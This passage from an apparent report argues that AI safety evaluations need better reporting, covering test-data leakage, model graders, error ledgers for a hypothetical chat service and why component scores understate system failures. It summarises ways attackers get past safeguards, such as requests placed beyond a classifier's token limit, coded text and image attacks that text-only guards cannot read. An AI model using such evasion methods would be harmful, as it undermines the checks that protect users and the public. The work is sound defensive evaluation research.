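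Poor-quality text is easier to define for a composite system than Ko and colleagues suppose. An input classifier screens each new turn of a conversation before it reaches the model, although they write that nobody can do this. Some text is also clearly unsuitable for a particular filter. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a model. The classifier processes only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each input. If the chat service used a classifier with this limit, an attacker could place a harmful request after the cut-off, where only the main model would process it. Under item 5(iii), the developer could report how many messages exceed the limit and what the service does with them.

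### When test data resemble training data

Leakage can occur even if no test example appears in the training data. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024), a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning in any field, defines leakage more broadly than Gallifant and colleagues do, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers that arises from how researchers collected, sampled, processed or modelled the data. For example, rescaling training and test data together causes leakage because the training data then carry information about the test data. The checklist requires authors to justify that their study is free of the main sources of leakage, which is stricter than requiring them to describe the datasets.

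Safety classifiers can score higher on prompts from the datasets they were trained on than on prompts from new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one) was 0.996. When Fomin held one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. The gap was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points with three other language models.

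One likely reason is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not conclude that such shortcuts caused the gap, since removing 14 suspect features barely changed the result. Using official test sets did not solve the problem, because their prompts had the same origin as the training prompts. The AUC was 0.997 on six datasets that came with their own test sets.

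Akhi held out types of attack instead of datasets. The classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the data, where 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. It scored 75.5% on a test where most attacks were of types absent from training, such as instructions in coded text. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66% on that test. Adding 24 examples of two missing attack types to the training data raised accuracy on a subset of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Enlarging the training set or the model had no comparable effect. The types of attack in the training data are much more informative than the number of examples, so a developer should list them.

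Akhi and Fomin appear to have tested the same published detector, from the security company ProtectAI. It caught 78.9% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in outside content such as documents) in Akhi's test and 8% in Fomin's. A buyer who saw only one figure would have little idea what to expect. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, likewise found that one safety classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts also used different kinds of attack, which may explain part of the drop.

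Developers can search for overlap between datasets, but the search will miss some of it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) includes an audit of a safety model's training data, which found a 27.1% overlap with a Russian test set. An English test set translated from the same original items showed an overlap of only 0.07%, because the method could not match text across languages. Checking where datasets came from can reveal overlap that their names don't show. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a new safety dataset overlapped by about 5% with each of two older ones and by 18.6% with a third, because the new dataset and the third shared a source. Developers often cannot check for overlap at all when a model comes from an outside supplier. *FUSE* (2026) notes that researchers cannot measure from inside a study whether a model's original training included the test material.

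### Leakage between components

Composite systems create more routes for leakage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own defence, CASCADE. It combines fixed rules, a component that compares each input with a set of reference texts, and an optional review by a language model. They had tested it on 5,000 records, and 412 of the 561 distinct reference texts also appeared in those records. The comparison component was therefore matching some test inputs against copies of themselves.

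Some test records also appeared in the system's reference set. Without the optional review, and counting referrals to a person as detections, the system caught 94.8% of malicious records with the shared records included and 94.9% after Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed them. But removing them also made the test easier, because most belonged to the hardest group. Among malicious texts in that group, the system caught 92.4% of those shared with the reference set and 83.2% of the others. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but a nine-point gap is enough to make the overall figure unreliable.

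About two thirds of the test records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone revealed the correct label. This wrapping made many records copies of each other, so the 5,000 records amounted to at most 1,286 independent ones. The developers also used no data from outside the test records to set the thresholds. On distinct texts without wrappers, the system caught 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless texts, compared with 94.8% and 11.7% on all records.

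The chat service's developer could cause leakage that no single component's report would reveal. Suppose the developer collects harmful messages that got past the input classifier and trains the output classifier on the replies to them. If the developer then includes the same messages in a test of the whole service, the output classifier will catch many of the replies because it was trained on similar ones. The reports on the two classifiers could each truthfully state that the classifier's training and test data do not overlap. To find the problem, the developer has to compare the whole-system test set with the training and tuning data of every component. Neither CONSORT-AI nor TRIPOD-LLM has an item that requires this comparison.

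### Graders that share the system's mistakes

Developers often use a language model to grade replies, because a large test produces more than people can read. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. A model that graded the others marked these shared mistakes as correct, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

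These were factual questions, so the percentages do not transfer to safety tests, but the same thing can happen there. If the chat service's main model gives dangerous instructions because it does not recognise the danger, a grader from the same family may also miss it and count the reply as safe.

Using another company's model as the grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies. A grader can also favour a system trained on output from the grader itself or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias. The average bias score was 23.6% when the same model generated the data and did the grading, 8.9% for two models in the same series, and 2.8% for different series in the same family.

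Item 7d of TRIPOD-LLM covers the qualifications, instructions, demographics and agreement of people who assess results. It suits human graders better than models. When the grader is a model, readers need its name, version, prompt and relationship to the system under test. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) is a good example of such disclosure. The researchers named the grader and its version, had another company's model regrade 250 responses, and had a person label 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture without seeing the grader's labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of 1 on whether a response was unsafe.

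Good agreement on one type of harm does not guarantee it on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model graders are better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The chat service's developer would need to check its grader on chemical weapons specifically. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and grader against known correct answers, so the developer should repeat the check when it replaces the main model.

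### A data statement for the chat service

A safety result can change several-fold depending on where the harmful test prompts came from. In *NodeSyn* (2026), the same safety classifier passed 13.7% of human-written queries about self-harm as safe, but 56.4% of those generated by a new method. Some of the generated queries may have been milder, so the higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, but a report that omitted the origin of the queries would be impossible to interpret. Near-copies can also make a result look more precise than it is. *FUSE* includes a set of 200 harmful queries, only 162 of them distinct, and treating all 200 as independent would make the margin of error about 10% too narrow.

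Harmless test messages need as much care as attacks. In Akhi's test, a detector from the company deepset caught every attack but also flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts. Its developers had reported near-perfect accuracy on their own data. Labels can also be wrong. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen apparent false positives and found that one, labelled harmless in the source dataset, explicitly requested software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

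The table lists what a safety report should disclose about test data and graders, with invented entries for the June release and its claim about nerve agents.

| Subject | What to state | Entry for the chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Origin, types of attack, number of distinct prompts | 1,050 distinct conversations, 700 by hired chemists and 350 by a language model, with separate results for each group |
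| Harmless traffic | Origin, share of difficult cases, how people checked the labels | 20,000 messages from the last week of May and 2,000 legitimate chemistry questions; two people checked 500 labels |
| Languages | Number of prompts in each | 850 harmful conversations in English, 120 in Spanish and 80 in Mandarin |
| Dates | When people wrote the test prompts, and the newest training text for each component | Harmful prompts from 20 May to 10 June; newest text for both classifiers 30 April; suppliers of the main model and monitor give no date |
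| Overlap | Which datasets the developer compared, by what method, and what it removed | Compared with all training and tuning data for the classifiers and monitoring prompt, including translations; 64 conversations removed; overlap with the suppliers' data unknown |
| Grader | Name, version, prompt, relationship to each component, human check | Named model from a company that supplies no component, with no part in labelling training data; two chemists graded 300 replies without seeing its verdicts, including 200 it had passed as harmless |

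The chemists need to read replies that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged replies would never find the failures the grader missed. The row on languages limits the safety claim, because the developer has no evidence about French or Arabic, and 80 conversations in Mandarin are too few to support a claim about rare failures in that language.

The developer can reduce, but not remove, the uncertainty about its suppliers' data. The main model is a fixed snapshot from 14 May and the monitor is one from 2 March, so neither can have been trained on prompts that the chemists wrote after those dates. The developer could also test the service on older public prompts with the same attack types and languages. If the service did much better on those than on the new prompts, leakage would be a likely explanation, and the developer should base its claim on the new prompts alone.

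## Reporting errors and their causes

Sound test data make a miss rate more trustworthy, but the rate doesn't show which cases the system got wrong or why. If a developer reports only that the system answered 1% of harmful requests, a customer cannot tell whether those failures had one cause or many, or whether a planned fix would prevent them. CONSORT-AI item 19 and item 22 of SPIRIT-AI, its companion for trial protocols, address this problem.

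### The wording of items 19 and 22

Under item 19, authors describe the "results of any analysis of performance errors". Liu and colleagues prefer investigators to base their definition of an error on earlier evidence, and they count anything from a small drop in accuracy to a wrong prediction or a failure to produce any output. Because "any analysis" specifies no method or minimum, a count of mistakes alone could satisfy the item.

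Authors also describe "how errors were identified". Investigators who wait for doctors to complain will find fewer errors than those who have a specialist re-read every scan, and the lower count could look like better performance. The phrase "where applicable" lets authors skip the item if they judge that it does not fit their system. Authors who did not plan or do an analysis must justify that, but Liu and colleagues do not explain what a good justification would be.

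Authors can also misread item 19. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, which describes a language model that pulls findings out of doctors' notes, treats the item as a request to explain how the system manages errors, and lists the checks that filter out invented findings. The paper reports its error analysis under a different item. Readers need that analysis more than the list of checks because it covers the errors that remained.

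In item 22 of SPIRIT-AI, Cruz Rivera and colleagues ask investigators to set out, before the trial starts, any plans to identify and analyse performance errors, or to justify having none. Readers can then compare the plan with the final report. Without a plan, investigators could look at the failures first and then define errors in a way that leaves out the embarrassing ones.

Both guidelines give the same reasons for these items. AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee, and the consequences could be catastrophic if many hospitals use the same system. For example, a change to a scan that no person would notice can completely alter the system's diagnosis. A fault in one version of a program can recur wherever that version runs, so it can affect more patients than one doctor who misreads scans. Knowing the errors also helps hospitals decide which patients the system is safe for.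 All of these reasons apply to a chat service too, where some users will deliberately look for failures.

Item 19 extends CONSORT's general item on harms, but errors and harms are different. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that a clinician may correct a wrong output before it hurts anyone. A correct output can also cause harm, for instance if it leads to more referrals than a clinic can handle. A report therefore needs to cover both errors and harms.

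### Turning a count into an analysis

Neither item explains how to analyse errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a review of AI trials, says that researchers still lack a clear understanding of how to do this. It counts three activities as error analysis: looking for patterns in the errors, comparing subgroups, and deliberately testing difficult inputs.

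These activities are part of a fuller procedure described in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). Auditors begin by stating what the system is for and what effect it should have. They map the system and the clinical work around it to find where errors could start. They also collect documents on the data, the model and earlier tests, and do this for each component if the system has several. They then test the system and decide what to do about the risks they find.

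A report should first define what counts as an error. Liu, Glocker and colleagues use a broad definition that includes correct outputs the system reached by a clearly flawed route, because such a route makes future errors likely. One of their examples is a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on the rest. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already treated.

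Investigators need to examine individual cases. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI for reading mammograms, includes a study of 9,581 examinations in which the software missed seven cancers at one threshold. The study described all seven, including their type and most of their sizes. Six were in women with dense breasts, which is a pattern only if a smaller share of the 61 cancers that the software found were in women with dense breasts.

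An audit of a hip fracture detector shows how to check such a pattern. The auditor noticed that many errors involved abnormal bones or joints, then had people label every such hip in the data, including those the system had read correctly. The error rate was 50% in this group and 2.5% overall. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have had no reason to avoid using the system on these patients.

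The hip auditor also scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Liu, Glocker and colleagues use these scores only to rank risks, and warn against treating any total as an acceptable level of safety. The last step is to state what will change. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use, while a hospital can add human checks, restrict the system or withdraw it. The hip auditor proposed further monitoring of patients with deformed hips, and excluding them if the problem proved systematic.

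DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early pilots, comes closer than item 19 to requiring such an analysis. Authors should explain how they defined and found significant errors by the AI, the supporting software or hardware, and users. They should then list these errors with their rate, apparent causes, possible effects on care and whether anyone could correct them. They should also report any harm to patients and how often users departed from the AI's recommendations. A developer could apply most of this to a composite system with little rewording.

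A high reporting score does not guarantee a good error analysis. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that two of 65 trials satisfied every CONSORT-AI item. One tested automated insulin delivery in children and the other tested software that helps doctors find stomach tumours. But the reviewers also counted an item as satisfied when it did not apply, so we cannot tell from their scores whether either team analysed its errors in depth.

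Martindale and colleagues found item 19 especially hard to apply to AI-delivered therapy and counselling, where an error can be subtle and difficult to verify unless it is obvious nonsense. A safety test of a chat service is easier in one respect, because the developer chooses the harmful requests and can define a failed reply before the test begins.

### Where failures arise in a composite system

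A component can make a mistake that has no effect on the final result. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* covers software that detects specific findings and judges whether each scan is abnormal. The software missed 38 opacities (cloudy areas that can be a sign of disease), but it classed 25 of those scans as abnormal. If a hospital sends every abnormal scan to a radiologist, at most 13 of the 38 would not reach one.

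Failures can also occur when one component passes too little information, or none, to another. Similarly, according to *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy*, a doctor can miss a growth because she does not recognise it, because something covers it, or because the camera never reaches that part of the bowel. Software that highlights growths on the screen cannot help with one that never appears there. An investigator who attributed every missed growth to poor recognition would recommend retraining the software when the real problem might be the camera's path.

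Errors can also come from how people respond to a model's output. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists who worked with a model missed a diagnosis in 35 of 920 reviews, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those 35. These 19 errors came from only six cases. In four of the six, pathologists found the cancer when they worked without the model, so the model had probably misled them. That comparison is needed to separate these errors from ones the pathologists would have made anyway.

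A person can also stop an error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. The advice reached the final notes in 67 of those visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the model. The trial is better evidence about harm to patients, but developers can work on fixing the errors found in the 115 visits.

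Many investigators do not report what people did with the AI's output. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviews 11 studies, of which three reported errors or malfunctions and none reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the AI. Such gaps make the causes of errors hard to establish afterwards. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* notes that a bad decision may depend jointly on the model, its input data, the local workflow, the user interface and the degree of human oversight.

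### A ledger for 1,000 harmful requests

Suppose the chat service's developer sends 1,000 requests through the June release, each a single message asking for help making a nerve agent. The developer counts a reply as a failure if two chemists agree that it would give real help. The ledger below gives invented results for each stage.

| Component | Requests or replies received | Stopped | Passed on |
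|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 1,000 requests | 900 | 100 |
| Main model | 100 requests | 60, by refusing | 40 |
| Output classifier | 40 replies | 30 | 10 |

Ten harmful replies got past the same three components and reached the user, so naming those components would not explain the errors. The developer needs to know what each component received, what it returned and what happened next. The second table traces the ten cases, including what the offline monitor and the staff did afterwards.

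| Cases | Input classifier (blocks at 0.7) | Output classifier (blocks at 0.5) | Monitor and staff | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Scores of 0.1 to 0.3 | Scores of 0.1 to 0.2 | Monitor flagged all four and staff acted | Both classifiers had few training examples in Spanish | Add Spanish examples and retrain both |
| 5–7 | Scores of 0.4 to 0.6 | Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 | Monitor flagged all three, but staff closed case 7 as harmless | Output classifier received the reply without the user's message | Pass on both together |
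| 8–9 | Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 | No score | Monitor flagged both and staff acted | Output classifier timed out and the service sent the reply unchecked | Send the standard refusal if no score arrives |
| 10 | Score of 0.68 | Score of 0.47 | Monitor did not flag it | Unknown | Keep for further study |

The developer should test each likely cause by changing one thing and running the stored reply through the classifier again. Using a fresh reply from the main model would make the result harder to interpret, because the model's output varies between runs. For cases 5 to 7, the developer can add the user's message to the stored reply. If the score then rises above 0.5, the hand-off caused the error. For cases 8 and 9, the developer can remove the time limit. A score of 0.8 would confirm that the time-out was the cause, while a score of 0.2 would mean that the classifier would have missed the reply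 anyway and the case has two causes.

A record of errors should allow more than one cause per case. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes this practice for software that assesses skin lesions in British hospitals. Three dermatologists and an AI expert review each missed cancer and decide which factors contributed. These factors include technical problems, an unusual lesion, poor AI performance, and a lesion that staff should not have submitted to the software.

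The four failures in Spanish should be reported with the total number of Spanish requests. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were in Spanish, the failure rate was 4% in Spanish and about 0.7% in the other languages. Four cases are too few to establish a difference, and Liu, Glocker and colleagues recommend confirming any subgroup finding in a larger sample. The developer should therefore test the retrained classifiers on new Spanish requests, not on the original four.

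Case 7 includes a human error, because a staff reviewer closed a correct flag and the account stayed open. The remedy depends on what the reviewer could see. If that was only the reply, the reviewer and the output classifier both lacked the same context, and extra training would not help much.

The order of repairs depends partly on how much harm each failure could cause. Suppose that only cases 8 and 10 contained workable instructions, the harm named in the safety claim, while the other replies gave partial help. The time-out caused two failures, but one of them gave workable instructions, and a time-out can affect a request in any language. The developer could reasonably fix the time-out before the more frequent failures in Spanish.

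The ledger should also include the 30 harmful replies that the output classifier stopped. These are near misses, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues want hospitals to report because other sites may lack the safeguard that prevented the harm. A business customer whose interface has the input classifier but not the output classifier would have received all 40 replies.

The ledger shows only that the twelve exempted laboratories, which bypass both classifiers, could have received between 40 and 940 harmful replies. The main model answered 40 of the 100 requests it received, but the other 900 were blocked before reaching it. To narrow the range, the developer would have to send those 900 requests directly to the main model.

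### Wrongly blocked requests

Developers need to report results for harmless requests separately. Suppose the developer also sends 2,000 legitimate chemistry questions through the service. The input classifier blocks 80, the main model refuses 40 of the remaining 1,920, and the output classifier blocks 20 of the 1,880 replies, so 140 questions, or 7%, get no answer. If the developer merged the two tests, it could report that the service handled 95% of 3,000 requests correctly. That figure would hide both the ten dangerous replies and the much higher failure rate on legitimate questions.

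The causes are likely to differ as well. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans and listed its 16 misses separately from its 69 false alarms. Movement during the scan accounted for 21 of the false alarms, tumours for 15 and calcified structures for 14, while five had no known explanation. The audit sorted the misses by type of bleed, which shows where they occurred but not why. Small size may explain some of them, since radiologists had described eight of the nine missed bleeds of the most common type as small or tiny.

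Graders find harmful replies that got through by reading what users received, and wrongful refusals by reading what the service blocked. Someone must also decide which blocked requests were harmless. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* defines a false positive as a "polyp" marked by the software that the doctor would disagree with, so the count depends partly on the doctor. The chat service's developer could ask two chemists who did not work on the classifiers to judge each blocked question, and could then report how often they agreed.

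Keeping both records also lets the developer see whether a fix causes new errors. If the service sends a standard refusal whenever the output classifier times out, cases 8 and 9 will not recur, but every harmless conversation with a time-out will also end in a refusal. The developer should repeat both tests after each change and publish the two results together.

### Publishing failures without helping attackers

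Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent could study a developer's list of failures and copy the prompts that worked. This gives developers a reason for secrecy that hospitals mostly lack, since a fractured hip does not change to avoid detection. It justifies withholding the prompts and replies themselves, as well as exact classifier scores, which could help an attacker adjust a request.

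The case for secrecy is weaker for categories and counts. The developer could publish an entry such as "hand-off fault, five cases, none now reproducible", along with the severity of the cases and the date of the repair. Customers would learn that the fault had existed and that the developer had tested the fix, while an attacker would learn little of use. The brain-scan figures are a medical precedent, since readers can understand the causes of the false alarms without seeing the scans. Anthropic's figures for how many people got past its classifiers in the public challenge are also counts like this.

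Some error categories would reveal weaknesses to attackers, such as "Spanish, four cases" if the developer published it before retraining the classifiers. The developer could delay that entry until after retraining, or use the broader label "language". Broad labels make it harder for outsiders to check how the cases were sorted, so two people should classify the cases independently and the developer should publish how often they agree. An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the full records.

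Withholding even the counts would hurt customers more than attackers. An attacker can probe the service directly and loses little if staff suspend the account. A hospital or school that tested the service itself with 1,000 requests about nerve agents would risk losing access to a service it depends on, so it has to rely on what the developer publishes. No repair is pending for Case 10, but the developer can still list it as one serious failure with no known cause.

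## From component scores to a claim about the whole system

Even with good figures for every component, multiplying them can understate how often the whole system fails. Suppose that, in separate tests, the chat service's input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, the main model answers 20% of them, and the output classifier misses 10% of harmful replies. The product is 0.2%, or two harmful replies per 1,000 requests, but ten harmful replies reached the user in the ledger of 1,000 requests about nerve agents.

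### Why the scores do not multiply

The separate figures can all be accurate. To get them, the developer sends all 1,000 requests straight to the main model, which produces 200 harmful replies, and then runs the output classifier on all 200. In the live service, the main model receives only the 100 requests that the input classifier missed, and the output classifier receives only 40 harmful replies.

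| | Tested separately | Measured in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier misses | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Main model answers | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Output classifier misses | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Harmful replies that reach the user | 0.2% (product) | 1.0% (product and count) |

The measured rate is five times the prediction because requests that get past one component tend to be harder for the next to stop. Suppose 300 of the requests are disguised, perhaps as questions about industrial accidents, and 700 are plain. The input classifier misses 90 of the disguised requests and 10 of the plain ones. When the main model receives all 1,000, it answers 130 of the disguised requests (43%) and 70 of the plain ones (10%). Even if the two components fail independently within each group, the main model will answer about 40 of the requests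 that the classifier misses (39 disguised and one plain), twice the 20 that the overall rates predict.

For two filters, there is an exact formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use it to calculate how often a harmful input gets past both:

joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

Here m1 and m2 are the filters' miss rates on the same inputs, and r is the correlation between their misses. If the filters fail independently, r is 0 and the formula reduces to the product of the miss rates. If they miss exactly the same inputs, r is 1 and the second filter adds nothing. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the joint miss rate minus the product, divided by the square-root term.

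In the ledger, 4% of requests got past the input classifier and drew a harmful reply. If the two failures were independent, the rate would be 10% times 20%, or 2%. The square-root term is 0.12, so r is about 0.17. Among the 200 requests that the main model would answer, the input classifier misses 20%, the output classifier misses 10%, and 5% get past both, so r is 0.25. Neither correlation is large, but the first doubles the failure rate expected under independence and the second multiplies it by 2.5.

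When two filters' misses are positively correlated, multiplying their miss rates understates the joint miss rate. For a given correlation, it does so by a larger factor when the filters are better. If each filter misses 10% of requests and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7% instead of 1%. If each misses only 1%, the same correlation gives 0.31% instead of 0.01%, about 31 times the product.

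The correlation r in the formula can reach 1 only when the two filters have equal miss rates, so values of r for different pairs of filters are not directly comparable. The formula also assumes that both filters judge the same input, so it can fail if the first filter rewrites the prompt before passing it on.

### Measurements on real safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that they chose because it refuses relatively few requests. The safeguards included a guard model (a language model trained to classify harmful text), two probes of the main model's internal activity and a filter for improbable wording. An automated search rewrote 100 harmful requests to get past each safeguard in turn.

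The researchers needed a baseline to judge whether two safeguards shared weaknesses, because some requests are easier than others whatever the defence. They ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets of successes. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from this baseline. Among pairs without the guard model, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association. The safeguards were therefore far from independent, but this may be due more to the requests than to any flaw the safeguards share.

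This test shows which harmful requests an attacker can get past each safeguard with a prompt tailored to that safeguard. It does not show whether any single prompt gets past two safeguards, which is what the formula concerns. Neither result predicts what happens when someone attacks the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured the assembled system's failure rate under attack, and in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, it was higher than the estimate they built from separate tests. The models are small and old, so the error may be a different size in current products, but those products still need to be tested as assembled systems.

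### How false positives add up

The system blocks a request, harmful or harmless, if any component blocks it. If three components err independently, the system's false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)(1 − f3), where each f is one component's rate. Five independent filters that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block 4.9%. When filters tend to block the same harmless requests, the total is lower, though never below the highest single rate. The chat service's three components blocked 4%, 2.1% and 1.1% of the legitimate chemistry questions they received, and together blocked 7% of all such questions.

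The assembled system can also do worse than the formula suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests implied that their full set of safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so the others receive different input than they did in their own tests. The researchers had also set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but this rate did not hold for other harmless text. A developer should therefore measure false positives on the whole service, with messages like those its customers send.

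### What a margin of error covers

Ten failures in 1,000 requests give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, well above the predicted rate of 0.2%. Only two of the ten replies contained workable instructions, the harm named in the safety claim. The interval for that harm is about 0.02% to 0.7%, which is much wider relative to the estimated rate. Even if the developer had found no workable instructions, the interval would extend to nearly 0.4%.

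The chat service's claim is about failures per million conversations, so the developer also needs to know how many conversations contain such requests. If ten in a million do, and 0.2% of those succeed, the expected number of failures is 0.02 per million. But the estimate of ten would come largely from the offline monitor, which also misses some of them.

These intervals assume that tested and future requests are drawn at random from the same pool, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better. Suspending accounts reduces the attacker's chances if staff act before an attempt succeeds.

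The choice of attack can matter far more than sampling error. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the guard model cut the success rate of the first attack from 74% to 3%. Three successes in 100 attempts would give a confidence interval with an upper limit below 9%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) rightly concludes from results like this that a red-team test, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards, is evidence about the search the testers carried out. It adds that no finite set of prompts can cover everything an adaptive attacker might try.

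### Do better safeguard scores mean a safer system?

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and Yu argued that better safeguard scores do not by themselves show that a deployed system is safer. Suppose the system in the ledger gets a new input classifier that catches 25 requests the old one missed, all of which the main model would have refused anyway. The new classifier also misses five requests that the old one caught, and the main model gives harmful replies to these five, which the output classifier lets through. The input classifier's miss rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the number of harmful replies reaching users rises from 10 to 15.

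A good score can also come from a different component than the one credited with it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many refusals came from a guard model and how many from the main model behind it. They sent 100 harmful prompts, disguised as code or formal logic, to each of two main models. The guard blocked 28 to 30, and the main models refused another 34 to 44. When the researchers put the harmful text in an image, the guard blocked none, because it could read only text. When they gave the guard the original, undisguised requests, which no real defender would have, it blocked 98. A typical table of results would describe all three set-ups the same way.

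The main model's own refusals can hide such a gap. In one system, the guard could not read images, yet 91 in 100 of these requests were refused because the main model refused them itself. With a more compliant model and no guard, 60% of the image attacks succeeded. Adding either of two text-only guards left the rate at 59% or 61%, while a guard that could read images cut it to 2%. A customer who kept a text-only guard but switched to the more compliant model would lose the protection that the first model had provided.

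Zhang, Guan and colleagues note that recovering the counts takes no extra work, because when a guard blocks, it replaces the reply with a fixed message. Recovering them is harder when an outside supplier applies its own filters. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports that two set-ups for answering biology questions passed a test of whether they separated hazardous requests from harmless ones. A later breakdown attributed 55.3 points of the result to the supplier's own blocking, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the two safeguards under test.

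A serious reply to Wu, Zhang and Yu is that some components guarantee a result whatever the others do. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the example of a check on a server that rejects refunds over a limit regardless of what the model writes. If the check works and every refund has to pass through it, testing that component alone provides most of the evidence needed to show that the system won't issue refunds over the limit.

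Component scores can also set a ceiling without any assumption about correlation. The output classifier missed 20 of the 200 harmful replies that the main model gave to the full set of 1,000 requests. However badly the failures overlap, no more than 20 of those requests can lead to a harmful reply reaching the user. This 2% ceiling is ten times the product, but it is sound and may be low enough for some harms. Positive correlation reduces the benefit of another filter, but the filter still helps if it blocks something that the others let through. The output classifier in the ledger did much worse than its separate score but still stopped 30 of 40 replies.

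Other safety-critical industries routinely rely on component evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers give customers a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) for the model as a component. Each safety case would state the conditions under which its claim holds and what the customer must do to maintain them. The paper considers a customer called RobotCorp that tries to use a safety case written for Google's internal deployment. RobotCorp would get the model, but not the staff and controls that made the original claim true.

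Component evidence can therefore support a claim about the whole system if the developer also states how the parts fit together. Wu, Zhang and Yu's conclusion still holds, because it concerns scores "by themselves". The ceiling applies only to the tested requests and main model, and the refund check gives no protection if a refund can be issued by a route that bypasses it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, reach a similar conclusion about tests of a model's alignment. For catastrophic risks, *SAGE* (2026), a proposed guardrail design, treats component scores as useful information that can never satisfy a release threshold.

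The best evidence for a new safeguard is what it adds to the existing ones. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a safeguard at Anthropic in which the model assesses each conversation after replying. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. They also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is better evidence of a safer system than the 78% figure, although they don't say how many such cases it found.

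### Results with and without safeguards

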